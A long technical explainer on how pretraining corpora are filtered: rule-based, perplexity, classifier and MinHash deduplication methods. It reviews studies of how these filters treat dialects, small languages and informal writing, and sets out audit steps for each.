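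Wikipedia can also be a poor sample of a language. Like Gopher, FineWeb2 requires each page to contain at least two common words. It chooses these words by their frequency in each language. This rule should have removed the English and German pages that GlotLID had labelled as Dagbani, but it removed very few. Penedo and colleagues found that the Dagbani list, which was built from Wikipedia, was full of English words because editors of small Wikipedias often paste in English articles to translate later. After they cleaned the Wikipedia text and rebuilt the list, the rule removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani pages.

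Word counts also depend on which program splits the text into words, and many languages have no program of their own. For these languages, FineWeb2 uses one made for a related language. It splits Sicilian, for example, with a program made for Italian. If the program splits the text badly, every rule that counts words gives unreliable results.

*DCAD-2000* (2025), a dataset in more than 2,000 languages, replaces hand-set thresholds with anomaly detection, which removes documents that look unusual compared with the rest. This avoids applying limits set for English to other languages, but it may also remove writing in a minority dialect when most of the corpus is in the standard variety.

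### Rules that recent corpora still inherit

FineWeb applies Gopher's rules with their original thresholds. FineWeb2 adapts many of them but keeps several the same for every language:

- a page must have 50 to 100,000 words
- it may have no more than one symbol, such as a hash sign, per ten words
- no more than 90% of its lines may start with a bullet point
- no more than 30% of its lines may end in an ellipsis
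- it must contain at least two words from the list of common words, although the list itself varies

Applying the same 50-word minimum across languages is odd, because 50 words of Greenlandic can express what takes well over 100 words in English.

FineWeb2 leaves out C4's rules because they seemed to make multilingual models worse, according to the project's page, Hugging Face's *FineWeb 2*. In *TAHAKOM LLM GUIDELINES AND RECIPES*, AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) still used them, along with rules from Gopher and FineWeb, to filter an Arabic corpus. A model trained on the raw text had an average accuracy of 33.61%. This rose to 34.00% after an address filter and C4's rules, then fell to 33.65% after the Gopher and FineWeb rules. These differences are small enough to be chance, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the full set of rules helps in Arabic. Burns, Parcalabescu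 and colleagues (2026) combine rules with newer, trained filters in their German corpus.

Rules can change as developers copy them. Gopher's original rule limits a page's mean word length, but *AboutMe* notes that Dolma's version uses the median, the length of the middle word when the words are sorted by length. *Mangosteen* (2025), which describes a Thai corpus, treats the median as Gopher's original rule. An auditor therefore needs the code as well as the name of the rule.

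### How to check a rule

A builder should collect text in each language that fluent speakers consider good, and run every rule on it separately, because an early rule in a sequence can hide the errors of a later one. The sample should include news, poetry, chat, product pages and dialect writing, since a test on Wikipedia alone will miss most of the errors described above. Translations of the same documents are especially useful. If a rule passes the English version and rejects the Thai one, the cause is probably the language rather than the content.

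The builder should first check how the program splits a few sentences into words, and have a speaker read the list of required words. For each rule, the builder should record the share of good pages it rejects and ask speakers to read some of them. Running each rule on known spam is also worthwhile, because a rule that rejects nothing, like the first Dagbani word list, does not help.

*Mangosteen* tested Gopher's limits on Thai text one at a time. It kept the upper limit on page length but raised the minimum from 50 words to 200. Most Thai documents had a median word length of three or four characters, so it also tried lowering the upper limit on that median from 10 to 5. This made no significant difference to how predictable the remaining text was to a language model. The lower limit of 3 deserves more attention because it would reject the Thai documents with a median of only two characters.

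## Removing pages by perplexity

A perplexity filter gives a whole page a single score for how predictable its wording is to a small language model, usually one trained on Wikipedia. Developers use the score to catch garbled text and keyword lists that pass rule-based filters, which test one feature at a time. But good writing that differs from Wikipedia can also score badly.

### The formula

A language model reads a text one token at a time and estimates a probability for each token from the ones before it. For a text of N tokens:

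perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it))

The sum covers every token in the text. The average inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If a model gives every token a probability of 1 in 300, the perplexity is 300, as if the model were guessing among 300 equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

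Perplexity depends on an average over tokens, so one surprising token raises it far more in a short text than in a long one. If a token's probability falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the perplexity of a nine-token sentence is multiplied by 2.8, while that of a 900-token page rises by only about 1%. A few dialect words will therefore rarely get a long page removed, but dialect grammar or spelling throughout the page can.

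### How CCNet sorts pages into thirds

Many later projects took their perplexity filter from CCNet, a pipeline by researchers at Facebook. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, process each crawl in four steps:

1. They remove repeated paragraphs, which make up about 70% of the text.
2. They label each page's language with fastText and discard pages that score 0.5 or less.
3. They compute each page's perplexity with a 5-gram model trained on the Wikipedia in that language.
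4. They split each language's pages into three equal parts: the head (lowest perplexity), the middle and the tail.

A 5-gram model estimates a token's probability from the four tokens before it, based on how often that sequence occurs in its training text. If the sequence never occurs there, the model uses shorter ones. Such a model needs little computing power and runs on ordinary processors, which *Rethinking KenLM* (2024) gives as the reason so many projects use KenLM, the software library behind CCNet's models.

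Wenzek and colleagues found that journalism and other well-written text ended up in the head, the group with the best perplexity scores. Lists of keywords scored badly, but so did some valid text, including speech-like blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. They decided not to delete anything based on its score, because some of the text that scored badly could be useful for particular applications.

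Later builders have often been stricter. *CCMatrix* (2019), a collection of translated sentences found on the web, used only documents with low perplexity. *AboutMe* gives CCNet's cut-offs as the 33.3% and 66.7% marks, so a builder discards two-thirds of the pages in every language by applying the first, or one-third by applying the second.

Some evidence suggests that the head is better training material. Wenzek and colleagues trained word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) on each third and tested them on analogies. English accuracy was 77.9% for the head, 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail. The gap was much smaller in Polish, with 65.3% for the head and 59.9% for the tail. Analogy tests do not measure how well a model handles informal writing or dialect, where the tail might have an advantage.

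CCNet had models trained on Wikipedia for only 48 of the 174 languages in its February 2019 crawl. Pages in the other 126 languages were left unscored and put into one file per language. This protects them from a poor filter, but a builder who collects only the "head" files will get no text in those languages.

### How a cut-off can separate two versions of a sentence

The scores in this example are invented. The two sentences mean the same thing, one in standard English and one in AAL.

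| | Standard English | AAL |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "She is usually working when I call." | "She be working when I call." |
| Average nats per token | 5.70 | 6.76 |
| Perplexity | 299 | 867 |
| Result with a cut-off of 500 | Kept | Removed |

The second perplexity is 2.9 times the first. At that ratio, a filter with a cut-off of 500 keeps the standard version and removes the other whenever the standard version scores between about 172 and 500. With a cut-off of 1,000, the filter would keep both of these sentences.

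The ratio is realistic for some models, since *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) reports a median ratio of 2.89 between AAL tweets and their standard English rewrites. But Yang used neural language models, which learn from far more varied text than Wikipedia. A 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia might produce a larger ratio because its training data contains so little informal writing, or a smaller one because it would also assign high perplexity to tweets in standard English.

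### What researchers have measured

Direct tests of Wikipedia-based perplexity filters on dialects are hard to find. Deas and colleagues included one such filter among the 16 they ran on equal numbers of web pages resembling African American Language (AAL) and mainstream white English. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the AAL pages, but the 16 included classifiers and large language models, so the total doesn't establish how the perplexity filter behaved. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, which suggests that using Wikipedia as a reference doesn't always penalise AAL. The comparison also doesn't isolate dialect, because the AAL pages were about a third shorter on average and the two groups may have differed in topic.

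The concern about learner English is based mainly on how the filter works. A sentence such as "I am living here since five years" is easy to understand but contains word sequences that are rare in Wikipedia.

Small languages have a further problem, because a model trained on a small Wikipedia will assign low probability to many ordinary words. CCNet's English model was trained on more than 40 times as much text as its Gujarati model. The spread of scores varied widely between languages, and Wenzek and colleagues suspected that this was due more to the size of each Wikipedia than to any shortage of good pages.

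The clearest measured loss concerns computer code. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mostly English corpus in which about 13% of the text was code. They scored the models on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers. A perplexity filter that removed half the corpus raised the average over 20 tests from 5.8 to 8.2, but lowered the score on symbolic problems, such as arithmetic and algorithms, from 13.2 to 7.9. A builder who looked only at the average would have missed this drop, which Seo and colleagues attribute to the loss of small but useful parts of the corpus. The result may not apply to dialects or to other perplexity filters, because it concerns code and the filter used a small neural model trained on the corpus itself.

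### Choosing a reference corpus and a cut-off

Wikipedia is a convenient reference corpus because it is free, fairly clean and available in many languages, but it contains very little conversation. CCNet's code lets users train the model on other text, so a builder can add fiction, forum posts and dialect writing. Someone has to check these additions, because any spam among them will make the model assign lower perplexity to spam.

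A single cut-off for every language is hard to justify, because the same score means different things under different models. Even scores from one model can be misleading when compared across languages. Under Yang's neural models, Khmer translations of English sentences had only about a quarter of the per-token perplexity of the originals, probably because the models' tokenizers split Khmer into tiny pieces that are easy to guess.

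CCNet avoids this problem by ranking pages only within their own language and splitting them into thirds. But the tail then holds a third of a language's pages whether most of them are spam or most are good. A better method is to have speakers of each language read pages at several score levels and set the cut-off where the text becomes unusable.

Some builders also remove pages with very low perplexity, which may consist of stock phrases or repeated text. Seo and colleagues tested a filter that discards the pages whose perplexity is farthest from the median in both directions. A minimum perplexity is less likely to remove dialect writing, which tends to score high, but it can remove legitimate formulaic text such as legal notices.

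Builders can also keep a sample of high-perplexity pages instead of removing them all. *AboutMe* lists GPT-3 and the Pile among the projects that sampled pages by quality score. Those projects used classifiers to score pages, but the same method works with perplexity. Suppose that, of 100 good pages in a dialect, four are in the head, 16 in the middle and 80 in the tail. Keeping only the head leaves four of these pages, while keeping the whole head, half the middle and a fifth of the tail leaves 28. Sampling also lets in more junk, so it suits projects whose other filters already remove most spam.

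### Using perplexity to catch scanning errors

Perplexity is easier to defend when a builder uses it to find a specific fault. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model trained mainly on French and English. Much of its text came from scanned documents, and the software that converts scans into text often produces strings of wrong letters. The team used CCNet's models to find the worst documents and set a separate perplexity limit by hand for each of four collections.

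| Collection | Contents | Highest perplexity kept |
|---|---|---|
| HAL | French scientific papers | 930 |
| Eurovoc | European Union documents in four languages | 1,500 |
| Theses | French doctoral theses | 2,000 |
| American Stories | Historical US newspapers | 2,310 |

HAL and Theses both contain French academic writing, but the perplexity limit for Theses is more than twice the limit for HAL. A single limit for both would have removed usable theses or kept badly garbled papers. The team chose limits below which it saw few scanning errors. This is evidence that the documents it kept are good, but it isn't enough to estimate how many good documents scored above the limits, for example because of old spellings.

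For books and newspapers from the French national library, the team first kept passages with a perplexity between 10 and 1,000. In a later version of the dataset, it instead used the scan-quality scores that came with the documents and kept documents rated at least 90 out of 100. A direct measure of scan quality is preferable where one exists, because it doesn't depend on how closely the writing resembles Wikipedia.

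Gouvert and colleagues also applied the range of 10 to 1,000 to ordinary web pages in French, German, Spanish and Italian. This use is harder to defend, because web pages can score above 1,000 for many reasons, including informal writing, and because the four languages had the same limits but different models.

### Filtering by token frequency instead

Seo and colleagues propose prior-based filtering, which doesn't need a language model. It counts how often each token occurs in the corpus, then calculates the average of the tokens' log frequencies and the standard deviation of their frequencies for each document. It removes the documents farthest from the corpus median on either measure. The method relies on ordinary prose mixing very common words, such as "the", with rarer ones in fairly steady proportions, which keyword lists and garbled text don't do.

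In the same experiment, this method raised the average score to 9.2, compared with 8.2 for the perplexity filter. It took 15 minutes, while the perplexity filter needed 216 hours of GPU time. The saving over a CCNet-style model would be much smaller, since 5-gram models already need little compute.

Prior-based filtering favours whatever is most common in the corpus, even though it doesn't compare pages with Wikipedia. Seo and colleagues added Chinese text to an English corpus and marked the most extreme 10% of documents for removal. When the Chinese text was 1% of the size of the English text, nearly all of it was marked. At 20%, the share marked fell to about a tenth, as it would if the filter chose at random. For Turkish text in the same two amounts, the shares were 50% and 20%.

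Seo and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a model can't learn a language from so little text. The argument is weaker for dialects, because a model already trained on standard English can learn something from a small amount of AAL, since the two share most of their vocabulary and grammar.

Their experiments do not cover dialects, but one test gives a rough idea of the risk. They inserted made-up rare terms into typical passages of 512 tokens and checked how many passages stayed in the middle half of the distribution. 98% did with seven terms, but only 67% did with nine. Dialect spellings are less rare than made-up terms, but they can occur far more than nine times in a passage of that length.

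Builders can adjust the method to protect a minority's text. When Seo and colleagues added an equal amount of code to the text used for counting frequencies, the score on symbolic problems rose from 11.1 to 12.2 and the overall average rose slightly. Builders could try adding dialect writing in the same way.

### How to check a perplexity filter

The best test material is parallel text, with passages in the standard variety and versions of them by speakers of each dialect. The passages should be about as long as a typical web page, because scores for single sentences vary too much. The builder should run both versions through the pipeline's own model and cut-off, then count how often only the standard version passes and how often only the dialect version does. If the first number is much larger, the filter is penalising the dialect itself, since the content is the same.

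The builder should also score good examples of chat, fiction, forum posts and learner writing, and record how many the filter would remove. In each language, speakers should read a random sample of the pages that the cut-off only just removes. If most of these are usable, the cut-off is too strict.

KenLM reports logarithms to base 10, so a program that treats them as natural logarithms will produce perplexities that are far too low. The filter may also mistakenly remove pages in languages that have no perplexity model, so the builder should list these languages and confirm that their pages are still in the corpus after this step.

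## Removing pages with trained quality classifiers

A quality classifier learns which features separate examples of good writing from ordinary or poor pages, whereas a perplexity filter needs only the good examples. Several leading open corpora, including DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, now rely on classifiers because models trained on the selected pages do better on standard tests.

### Three ways to define a good page

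OpenAI built an early and influential classifier for GPT-3. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the classifier's good examples were Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three. The other examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages. A simple statistical model learned from the words in both groups to estimate the probability that a new page belongs with the good examples.

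The filter then keeps pages partly at random. For each page, it draws a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones are rare, and keeps the page if that number is greater than 1 minus the page's score. A page with score s therefore has a (2 − s)^−α chance of being kept, where α sets how strict the filter is.

| α | Chance of staying with a score of 1 | With 0.5 | With 0 | Share of all pages kept |
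|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 50% | 59% |
| 3 | 100% | 30% | 13% | 24% |
| 9 | 100% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 6% |

The last column comes from *The Pile* (2021), which copied the rule but used only Reddit-linked pages as good examples. OpenAI had chosen α to match the distribution of scores in WebText. *The Pile* set α to 3 because that gave the amount of text needed, a reason unrelated to what the discarded pages contained.

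In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) changed the good examples. They trained the fastText classifier for DCLM on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half random web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from popular posts on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. DCLM keeps the 10% of pages with the highest scores.

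This choice of examples made a large difference. Li and colleagues trained models that differed only in this choice and averaged each model's results over 22 tests, again on a scale where random guessing scores 0. The model scored 41.0 when the examples were instructions and explanations, 37.5 with a mix like GPT-3's, 35.7 with Wikipedia alone and 34.7 with Reddit-linked pages alone. Wikipedia is therefore a questionable default even for developers who care only about test scores.

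FineWeb-Edu uses ratings instead of a collection of good texts. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings, used it to score all of FineWeb, and kept the pages with a predicted rating of at least 3. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that this threshold leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion.

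| Filter | What makes a page good | Where the developers define it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | It resembles Wikipedia, books or pages that were popular on Reddit | The choice of good examples and α |
| DCLM | It resembles answers to instructions and simple explanations | The choice of good examples and the 10% cut-off |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama 3 would probably rate it as educational | The rating instructions, the choice of rater and the minimum rating |

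### Whose writing GPT-3's filter scored highly

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description, using public collections in place of OpenAI's own. They applied it to 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. The articles are all broadly the same kind of writing, and each school's location can be matched with census data.

The filter's scores depended heavily on subject and style. On a 100-point scale, among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. These estimates hold the other features constant.

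The researchers then averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant.

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| 14 percentage points more of the county's population is urban | +1 point |
| 17 percentage points more local adults have college degrees | +1 point |
| Local homes are worth twice as much | +1 point |
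| The school has four times as many students | +1 point |
| The school is public rather than private | +1.5 points |

Each effect is small, but they can add up. Suppose one public school is in a fully urban county and another is in a fully rural one. If the urban school also has 40 percentage points more college-educated adults nearby, homes worth four times as much and four times as many students, the regression predicts an average score about 12 points higher for it.

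However, all these factors together account for only 14% of the variation between schools (R-squared = 0.14). Many rural schools score well and many urban ones score badly. The schools were also not a random sample, since all used the same website template. The census data describe neighbourhoods rather than the students who wrote the articles.

The effect on the corpus depends on how strict the filter is. Under GPT-3's rule, which gets stricter as α rises, a page scoring 0.30 has a 20% chance of being kept when α is 3, and a page scoring 0.18 has a 17% chance. When α is 9, the chances fall to 0.84% and 0.46%, so the first page is nearly twice as likely to be kept.

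Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter with three other standards of quality:

- **Factual news.** Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had no significant difference in scores.
- **Essay grades.** Among 12,100 essays from an English test for non-native speakers, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' grades was only 0.12. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than essays on whether to travel in a group.
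- **Literary prizes.** Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and lower even than fan fiction.

These results show that "high quality" is a misleading name for the text OpenAI's filter keeps, because the filter measures how closely a page resembles its good examples, including in subject and genre. OpenAI did not design the filter to check facts or judge poems, so the results are not evidence that it fails to remove spam.

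### Newer classifiers still respond to style

A rating for educational value should depend on what a page teaches. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether it does by having a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed the model to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

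| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that passed only after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column uses a threshold of 3. The paper's summary gives the FineWeb-Edu figure as about 7%. Both numbers are large for a filter that keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's text. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined, from science to books and literature.

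Some of the increase may be deserved, because the rewriting model could have removed clutter or made explanations clearer, which would make a page better for teaching. These classifiers also process at most 512 tokens, so a more compact version may fit more of its content within that limit. The experiment therefore gives an upper estimate of the effect of style alone.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had students rate 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1, a later version of the model that rated pages for FineWeb-Edu. The researchers had selected pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages. But the gap suggests that part of the problem lies in Llama's ratings, and a small model that copied them perfectly would reproduce it.

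The classifier is therefore more likely to remove informal writing, such as a chatty blog post about photosynthesis, than an encyclopedia-style page with the same facts. The experiment did not include dialects, which other researchers have examined in audits of quality filters.

### Why these filters help

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found that classifiers help by removing noise. Developers often assume that they help by finding web pages that resemble the good examples. The researchers trained small models on increasingly strict selections of web text, using five different sets of good examples. Accuracy on a school science test generally rose as the selection became stricter. But for every set except the one made from the science test itself, the models eventually became worse at predicting the good examples.

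An ideal classifier gives a page the score p / (p + q), where p is how common such pages are among the good examples and q is how common they are among ordinary web pages. If celebrity profiles make up 4% of the good examples and 2% of the web, they score 4 / (4 + 2), or 0.67. If step-by-step science explanations make up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web, they score 0.91. The classifier therefore ranks the explanations higher, even though profiles are four times as common among the good examples.

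To score high, a page must therefore differ from ordinary web text as well as resemble the good examples. This is useful when ordinary web text is mostly junk, but it can also lower the score of good everyday writing because much of the web is written in a similar way.

In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier to select 20% of a web corpus, then used that selection as the good examples for filtering the corpus again. A model trained on the top 1% from the second round was 53.8% accurate, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the 20% selection itself. The researchers conclude that quality filtering is useful mainly for removing bad pages at scale, rather than for finding a tiny set of excellent ones.

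If so, a loose filter might provide much of the benefit while discarding fewer well-written pages, but the evidence on strictness is mixed. In DCLM's tests, keeping the top 10% of pages gave an average score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) compared six settings of GPT-3's rule, and Gururangan and colleagues cite it as evidence that aggressive filtering makes models worse. The best setting seems to vary with the classifier and the corpus, so a builder can't safely copy it from another project.

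### How length becomes a sign of quality

A classifier can use any feature that separates its two groups of examples, including features unrelated to quality. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained with OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers that are shorter than most web pages, learned to give short pages higher scores. GPT-3's filter instead gave higher scores to longer articles.

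Changing the mix of lengths among the good examples did not remove the length bias. It disappeared only when the researchers chose ordinary web pages about as short as the good examples. A classifier trained on another collection, KnowledgePile, didn't have this bias, so builders need to test for it each time they change the examples. Depending on its direction, the bias matters for groups who mostly write short posts online or for those who mostly write long articles.

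### Using a classifier in other languages

Most of these classifiers were first built for English, and they can fail badly when applied unchanged to another language. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, tested FineWeb-Edu's classifier on 10,000 Portuguese pages rated by GPT-4o. At a threshold of 3, its F1 was 48 out of 100, compared with 82 when its developers tested it on English. A classifier the researchers trained on 110,000 rated Portuguese pages reached 77.

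The English classifier may have done even worse than this suggests. Its precision was 45% and its recall 50%. If these are averages over the "educational" and "not educational" groups, a program that rejected every page would get almost exactly the same scores when about 10% of pages are educational.

Training a separate classifier for each language avoids this failure, but the classifiers may still differ in what they treat as "educational". In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) had a Google model rate more than a million Romanian pages and trained a small classifier on the ratings. Pages about food and dining made up similar shares of the unfiltered Romanian and English corpora, but the Romanian filter increased their share while the English one reduced it. The filtered Romanian corpus also had much less science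 and mathematics than the English one.

Many languages have too few good examples to train their own classifier. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this with a multilingual model that represents texts with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers. A classifier trained on those numbers can score text in languages it wasn't trained on. The table shows the average accuracy of French models trained on text selected by different classifiers.

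| Languages used to train the classifier | Average accuracy in French |
|---|---|
| No classifier | 39.5% |
| French | 40.9% |
| Other Romance languages, such as Spanish and Italian | 40.6% |
| Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic | 41.5% |

The Nordic classifier scored highest, but it led the French one by only 0.6 points. Changing the random sample used to train a classifier shifted French results by as much as 0.8 points, so the ranking could easily change. More usefully, a classifier trained without any French did about as well as one trained on French.

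It isn't clear what the Nordic classifier detected. Turki and colleagues suggest that it may have picked up formatting common to the good examples in every language, such as Wikipedia's layout or the structure of instructions and answers. Selecting pages for that formatting would improve test scores, but would also apply one idea of good writing to languages with other conventions.

Their results are also evidence against using one cut-off for every language. With a classifier trained on many languages, keeping 15% of the French text instead of 10% raised average accuracy from 40.6% to 42.1%. In Arabic, keeping 56% worked better than keeping 10% or 20%, although the stricter selections left so little text that the models had to train on it repeatedly. These are all large languages with plenty of web text, so the method still needs testing on the small languages that would benefit most.

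### Do higher test scores justify the filters?

The strongest argument for quality classifiers is that they produce better models. Penedo and colleagues trained models of the same size on equal amounts of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. With FineWeb-Edu, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. A model trained mainly on DCLM's corpus scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, and took less than a sixth as much computation to train. Reducing computation this much helps smaller organisations, including those that build models for neglected languages.

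Avoiding classifiers can lower a model's test scores. *Dolma* used rules instead, citing earlier arguments against model-based quality filters. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on Dolma averaged 35.0 over their 22 tests, while one trained on the finished DCLM corpus averaged 44.1. The two corpora differ in other ways, but DCLM's experiments suggest that the classifier accounts for much of the gap.

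These gains show improvement only at what the tests measure. MMLU includes US history and US law, and ARC comes from American school exams. FineWeb-Edu's instructions specified grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so a large gain on ARC is unsurprising. Translating the tests doesn't remove this American slant. The Romanian filter raised scores on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag (a test of choosing sensible endings), but all three were translated from English.

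The overlap between training examples and tests can be even closer. Turki and colleagues' examples of good text included questions from MMLU and from Include, a test built from local exams in many languages. They then used versions of both tests to measure how well the filtering worked. Higher scores on them are therefore weak evidence that the selected text is better in general.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how much the vocabulary of a corpus affects test results. For each corpus and test, they calculated:

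mismatch = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is a word's share of all the words in the test, and P(w) is its share of the corpus. A lower value means the words common in the test are also common in the corpus. The researchers trained models on C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu and compared them on eight tests. On every test, the corpora with closer vocabulary produced higher scores. FineWeb-Edu did best on ARC and other knowledge tests, but the older, rule-filtered C4 beat both newer corpora on HellaSwag and on a test of everyday physical tasks.

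To test whether vocabulary makes a difference, Kim and colleagues selected the fifth of FineWeb-Edu's documents whose words best matched seven of the tests. A small model's average accuracy on those tests rose from 59.1% to 61.9%. On four other tests it rose only from 42.6% to 43.4%, which is within the normal variation between training runs. The vocabulary measure did not predict results on tests of grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English, so vocabulary can't explain everything. Still, a developer can raise a benchmark average partly by choosing text with vocabulary similar to the benchmark's.

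An average score can hide differences between kinds of text. Penedo and colleagues found that the model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, while the model trained on plain FineWeb was better at predicting tweets in AAL and posts from Reddit and from 4chan and Gab, two sites known for extremist content. The educational filter seems to remove ordinary informal writing along with abusive text, and a school science exam would not show either change.

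Benchmark gains are a good reason to use a classifier for a model that will mostly answer factual questions in standard English, but a much weaker one if the model must also understand teenagers, dialect speakers or people discussing local matters. Li and colleagues say their testbed needs to expand in areas that include fairness and multilingual performance. Without tests in the language that these users write, nobody can tell whether the filter helps or harms them.

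### How to check a quality classifier

A builder can check a classifier in five steps, using the same version and threshold as the pipeline:

1. **Change the style and keep the content.** Repeat the perplexity filter's test with parallel dialect passages, and add pairs that differ in style, such as an encyclopedia article and a conversational explanation of the same facts.
2. **Change the length.** Cut good pages to several lengths and score each version. If scores change sharply, retrain the classifier with good examples and ordinary pages of similar lengths.
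3. **Compare it with speakers' judgments.** In each language, ask fluent speakers to rate a few hundred pages using the instructions that the language model received. Include enough pages that the speakers consider good, and calculate what share of them the classifier keeps. Overall accuracy can look high even if the classifier rejects everything, because most web pages are poor.
4. **Read what it removes.** Ask speakers to read pages just below the threshold, grouped by subject and genre. Poetry, personal writing and local news deserve particular attention.
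5. **Test several thresholds.** Train small models on the text that each threshold leaves, and include at least one test in every language or dialect the model should serve. None of these tests should share questions with the classifier's good examples.

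## Removing duplicate text

Deduplication compares pages with one another to find repeated text, such as a news agency story that appears on hundreds of sites, whereas the filters described so far assess each page on its own. Later pipelines largely follow the methods of *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). There is less evidence on whether deduplication treats languages and dialects unequally than there is for the other filters, because researchers have studied the question much less.

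### How MinHash finds near-copies

Exact copies are easy to find because they have identical fingerprints. The *Olmo 3* team first removed them within each crawl, then compared the crawls with each other, which removed another 43% of the remaining documents. But a single changed date gives a page a new fingerprint. To catch such near-copies, most projects use MinHash, which works in five steps:

1. It lists every run of a few consecutive words on a page, such as "the council will meet on" and "council will meet on Monday".
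2. A hash function turns each run into a number, and the program keeps the smallest. It repeats this with many different hash functions.
3. It divides the resulting list of numbers into bands.
4. It matches two pages if all the numbers in at least one band are the same.
5. It joins matching pages into clusters and keeps one page from each cluster.

The similarity of two pages, s, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two pages together. For any one hash function, s is also the probability that both pages have the same smallest number. With r hashes per band, a whole band agrees with probability s^r. With b bands, the probability that at least one agrees is:

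P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

FineWeb2 uses runs of five words and 14 bands of eight hashes, the same settings as FineWeb. Dahir used runs of three words and 16 bands of four hashes for Somali.

| Similarity | Match with 14 bands of 8 | Match with 16 bands of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 89% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 99.8% |
| 0.8 | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

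Dahir's bands match many pages that are only loosely alike, so he calculated the exact similarity of each matched pair and required at least 0.8. This removed 11% of the Somali documents. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) used FineWeb2's bands for Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, but also required each match to have an estimated similarity of at least 0.8.

Clustering can remove pages that are less alike than the settings require. If page A matches B and B matches C, all three join one cluster, even if A and C have little in common.

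### Choices that can affect languages differently

**Splitting text into words.** Changing a word changes every run of words that contains it, so near-copies are harder to detect in languages that express the same content in fewer, longer words. Suppose two towns publish the same notice with three scattered words changed. If the notice has 100 words in English, the two versions share 81 of 111 different runs, and FineWeb2's settings match them 69% of the time. If it has 50 words in Greenlandic, again with three changed, the versions share 31 of 61 runs and are matched only 6% of the time.

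The same problem arises in scripts without spaces, such as Thai, if the program splits text only at spaces. To find duplicates, FineWeb2 uses the same word splitters as for its rules, including those borrowed from related languages. Alrashed and Orabona instead used runs of five characters, which need no splitter but cover more content in Chinese than in English.

A lower similarity threshold removes more templates and reposts, but also more pages that add something to a shared text, such as a news agency story to which a local paper has added paragraphs. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes settings meant to catch pairs with a similarity of 0.9, a stricter threshold than the 0.8 many projects use.

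FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, because removing them across the whole archive gave worse results. Removal across the archive left only 10% of the text in one crawl from 2013. Penedo and colleagues trained one model on this remaining text and another on a deduplicated version of the text that had been removed from the same crawl. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The remaining text contained more advertisements and keyword lists, probably because good pages tend to reappear in later crawls while some junk appears only once.

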